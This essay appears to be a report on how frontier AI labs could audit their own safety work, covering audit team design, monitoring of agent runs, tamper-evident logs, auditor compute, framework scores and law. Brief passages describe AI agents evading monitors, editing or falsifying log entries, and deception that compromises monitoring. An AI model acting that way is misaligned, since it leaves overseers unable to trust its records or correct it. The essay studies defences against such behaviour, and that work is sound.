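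Schuett acknowledges that audits cause delays. He thinks auditors at OpenAI would probably have found flaws in some of the risk assessments it did before releasing GPT-4, and that fixing them might have taken weeks or months. An audit team also costs money, and achieves little unless its members are able and willing to find faults. JPMorgan had internal auditors in 2012, but its regulator later ordered the bank to improve their work. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but Schuett found none on AI companies and calls the benefits "somewhat speculative".

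He suggests starting with a head of audit and two full-time staff, and growing to between three and five staff over two years. A written charter would give them access to documents, meetings and people, and the head of audit would tell the board if a manager refused. At least two auditors would spend perhaps two to four weeks on each audit. They could recalculate a risk estimate, or ask an engineer to break a policy and see whether anyone notices. Outsiders would review the team's work every two or three years.

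Schuett made this proposal before labs ran agents in large numbers. Five people can still test whether a control works, but they could read only a tiny part of what the agents at OpenAI or Anthropic produce.

### Four choices in designing the team

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed design in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They discuss what a team should audit, who should do the auditing and how often, and what information the auditors should see.

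Auditors can examine a model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Auditors of a model might check whether a test for dangerous abilities measures what it should. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly and the work can delay a release. Auditing systems such as access controls and monitoring shows whether safeguards work in practice, but not how dangerous the model would be without them. Auditing decisions is cheapest and its findings stay valid longest, but auditors may approve procedures that nobody follows. In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, yet left known security flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

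A lab can staff its internal audit with employees, a contractor or both. Employees know the systems and can work without sending secrets outside, but the public may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. A contractor looks more independent, though it may also want to sell the lab consulting, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the lab who brings in specialists for particular jobs. To protect secrets, the specialists might not see the most sensitive records, which would leave them dependent on employees' answers to structured questions.

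Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas once a year. The authors think yearly audits also suit decision-making at AI labs, with more frequent audits of areas that change quickly or have had a serious incident. Auditors can also do an unplanned audit in six to eight weeks, but that might still be too slow. If OpenAI had started one when a team first noticed the agents' message board in late May 2026, it would have finished in July, around the time of the Hugging Face attack.

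Continuous auditing, in which software constantly checks controls, would be faster. But somebody then has to audit the software, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that automating this second check as well can lead to an "infinite regress".

The last choice is how much access to give auditors. They can confirm that a good policy exists without interviews and incident records, but they need these to check that anyone follows it. They also need logs and test results to say much about whether technical safeguards work. A lab could protect its most sensitive material by letting auditors examine it in a "clean room", a locked-down workspace from which they cannot copy anything. If the lab still refuses access, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check.

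### An imagined audit of an unreleased model

Gomez and colleagues include a sample risk register, which scores risks by likelihood and impact. The theft of a model by a foreign state scores 15. Misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8, the lowest on the list, and nobody has yet assessed it. After the Hugging Face attack, a lab would have good reason to raise that score and extend the entry to misuse by agents. The invented audit below follows the paper's stages, from risk register to report.

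Suppose a lab's staff use an unreleased model to run agents. The head of audit works out how an agent could cause harm by entering a system it has no permission to use. For that to happen, access controls would have to let the agent in, the monitor miss it, or people respond too late. Auditors can test each safeguard. The board approves 60 days of staff time to audit the monitoring and gives the auditors access to logs, monitoring rules and employees.

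The auditors first review the control's design. The lab's policy requires monitoring of every agent run, and each approved launch program sends its transcripts to the monitor, so the design looks sound. They then check whether the control works. In one week, the system that assigns processors recorded 60,000 runs, but the monitor received only 57,000 transcripts. The auditors trace the missing 3,000 to a launch program that a research team wrote in March and never registered.

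Next, they have an engineer tell an agent to attempt a forbidden but harmless action. The monitor flags it within a minute, but the alert goes to a mailbox that nobody has read since a reorganisation. The auditors write up both problems.

| Part of the report | What the auditors write |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | The monitor missed 5% of runs in the sampled week, and no one read its alerts |
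| Consequence | An agent could misuse the model for weeks before anyone responded |
| Recommendation | Block unregistered launch programs, and send alerts to a person on duty |
| Managers' response | They accept both changes but think the rating should be "medium" |
| Owner and deadline | Head of security, 30 days |

The head of audit gives the report to the board's audit committee and informs senior managers. Managers can correct factual errors but cannot change the rating. After the deadline, the auditors compare the two sets of records again and close the finding only if the numbers match and someone answers a test alert.

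The auditors still don't know what happened in the 3,000 unmonitored runs. They cannot read every run, so they need a model to review them. The lab offers its own monitoring model, which would run on processors that the research team also wants that week.

### The auditors' own models, tools and computing power

An internal audit team could follow the design by Gomez and colleagues or the one by Schuett, have its own budget and report directly to the board, and still lack technical independence. In the sample audit plan by Gomez and colleagues, each entry lists the days of work and the information required, but no computing power. Schuett's list of resources for an audit covers staff, time and money. Gomez and colleagues warn that automated audit tools need oversight, but they don't explain how to test a model that reads transcripts, or suggest that auditors use one from another company.

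*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to filling this gap, although it is about outside auditors. It says auditors should have enough computing power to run and repeat tests, software for inspecting logs, and a secure environment in which the company cannot watch or influence the tests. Several of its ideas would also help an internal team.

**Computing power.** Brundage and colleagues do not say how much computing power auditors should get or who should decide. A board could reserve a fixed number of processor hours each quarter, just as a listed company's audit committee decides how much money it needs. OpenAI's promise of a 20% share for safety research shows why the board should write down the amount and the dates. If the board reserved 20,000 hours and the auditors needed only 12,000, researchers could use the other 8,000 only after the head of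 audit released them.

The strictest audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* would use tamper-evident logs. A common way to build one is to calculate a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's hash. If an agent edits entry 500, that entry's hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Auditors can detect the edit by recalculating the hashes and comparing the result with a copy of the latest hash, kept where neither developers nor agents can reach it.

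This does not help if an entry was false from the start, as some were in the Hugging Face case, so auditors would also need records that agents cannot access. Auditors can look for missing entries by comparing the processor time the lab's hardware supplied with the time its known jobs used. An unexplained 800 hours might be a clerical error or a run that nobody disclosed. Brundage and colleagues say this comparison is technically hard, and expect auditors to take the company's figures on trust in less demanding audits.

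**Checking which model answered.** An auditor might test one version of a monitoring model and then, after an update, unknowingly rely on another. Brundage and colleagues propose statistical "signatures" to confirm that the model a company uses is the one auditors examined. Suppose the tested version answers yes to a certain question 70% of the time. If auditors ask that version the question 1,000 times, they should get about 700 yeses, usually between 670 and 730. If they get 600, they are probably using a different version. In practice they would ask many different questions, because two versions might answer any single question the same way.

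**Models from several companies.** At the strictest level, several audit teams would check the company with "no shared dependencies", which should rule out all of them using the same model to read the evidence. METR more directly advised Anthropic to use several language models for important checks. Internal auditors could do this without sending transcripts outside the company if one of the models was freely downloadable and ran on the lab's own processors.

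Auditors also need to keep their test material away from developers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on it without the auditors' consent. This would matter for planted faults, because a monitor trained on them would score well without being better at finding real faults. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software from OpenMined that is meant to protect both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

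### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

Few AI companies have publicly committed to auditing their own safety work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0%, for a policy that did not mention the subject, to 100%, for one that met the highest standard. One researcher gave each initial score, and two others reviewed them all.

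Seven companies scored 0% for internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, because it wrote that its policy was subject to the company's usual governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". Microsoft did not make clear whether the auditors would assess AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedures. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%.

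These scores measure published promises. Meta and NVIDIA have internal audit teams, according to Schuett, but their safety policies do not mention using them to check AI risk. The companies could extend these teams' work to AI risk, which should be easier than creating new teams. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped to write G42's policy.

The companies did better on external audit, where G42 scored 90%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%. But none of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

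Some policies have changed since the researchers scored them. They used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, but the company published a separate compliance framework that December and a new version of the policy in February 2026. Under the current policy, the board sees comments from internal critics, and outsiders review some risk reports. These checks are useful, but the critics and outsiders respond to a report that managers have prepared, whereas internal auditors would choose what to examine.

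### Four levels of assurance from outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to audit whole companies, because an audit can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company. For example, auditors might approve a well-protected public chatbot while staff use a more dangerous version internally. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

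| Level | Typical length and cost | What auditors do | What they could still miss | When the authors thought it feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Test one system and largely trust the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Interview staff, inspect records and repeat some of the company's tests | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
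| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Examine any system or decision, and monitor continuously | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Use several independent teams, surprise inspections and hardware checks | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Perhaps late 2027 |

The paper recommends the first level for all leading AI developers and the second, in the near term, for the most advanced. Its last two dates depended on significant investment beginning soon. At the third level and above, a company could not pay its own auditors. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might get more work if labs adopted the scheme.

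METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic drew on interviews and computing records, which gave it some features of the second level, but it focused on the speed of the company's research rather than the company's whole approach to risk.

Brundage and colleagues do not think internal audit is independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself, and they say little about how outside auditors should use it. US financial auditing standards could serve as a model. They let outside auditors use internal auditors' work if they first assess the internal auditors' competence and objectivity and test some of their work. In the imagined audit, an outside team could compare the processor records with the monitor's records for a different week. If the records matched, the team could rely more on the internal team's follow-up and spend its time elsewhere.

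This would work less well for the 3,000 unmonitored runs. If the internal auditors had used the lab's own model to read them, the outsiders would need to read a sample themselves or use another model. The internal auditors should also record which model and version they used for every finding, because the outsiders would need to know.

### What the law requires

The European code comes closest to requiring internal audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. But the code lists internal and external auditors only "if available", according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, so a company can comply without an internal audit team.

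The code requires companies to provide computing power to the people who manage risk as well as to evaluators. Risk managers must also get enough staff, money and information to do the job. This goes further than the internal audit designs, but the code sets no minimum amount and does not require companies to reserve computing power for reviewers.

Companies that don't sign the code can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later.

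California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their internal governance practices and how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Brundage and colleagues expect a second-level audit to cost about as much as the maximum fine. Because a company can be fined for breaking commitments in its framework, the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave out any promise of an internal audit.

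New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Brundage and colleagues note that the risks they want auditors to examine largely match those covered by the RAISE Act, SB 53 and the European rules.

### What Anthropic's stock listing adds

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so it must now have its accounts audited under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which was passed after Enron's collapse. Section 404 of the act also requires a listed company's managers to assess its controls over financial reporting each year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must give an opinion on those controls too. Newly listed companies normally have until their second annual report to comply with Section 404.

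Anthropic did not claim "emerging growth company" status in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which would have exempted it from the auditor's opinion on controls. It applied to list on Nasdaq, which, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require an internal audit team. Most listed companies have one anyway, and Anthropic may find it hard to meet Section 404 without one.

These audits cover financial accounts, so an auditor would check whether Anthropic had recorded its revenue from Claude correctly, but not whether Claude could help someone make a biological weapon. A safety problem would matter to the audit only if it affected the accounts, for example through a lawsuit that might cost the company a large sum. Anthropic must also avoid materially misleading investors about safety, but that duty does not require anyone to audit its risk reports.

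The two kinds of audit could still overlap. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and reviews proposed changes. If this includes billing software, the financial auditors may need to test how well Claude's reviews catch errors. Safety staff could use the results, because they also rely on Claude as a reviewer. Anthropic could also hire internal auditors for its accounts and later have them audit safety too, provided it added people who understood AI to the team.

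A safety audit team at Anthropic would report to a board whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect most of the directors. On other shareholder votes, a single share held by a company the co-founders control carries 50.1% of the votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which he thought looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Auditors who criticised a decision by the founders would need directors willing to act on the criticism.

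Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether a release could still be paused after a missed revenue target. Internal auditors could do this better than investors. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking board minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns, and looking for cases in which the company's safety policy stopped or changed a decision. Auditors at Anthropic could compare those decisions with its sales forecasts from the time, and tell the board if reviewers tended to be overruled in quarters when revenue was short.
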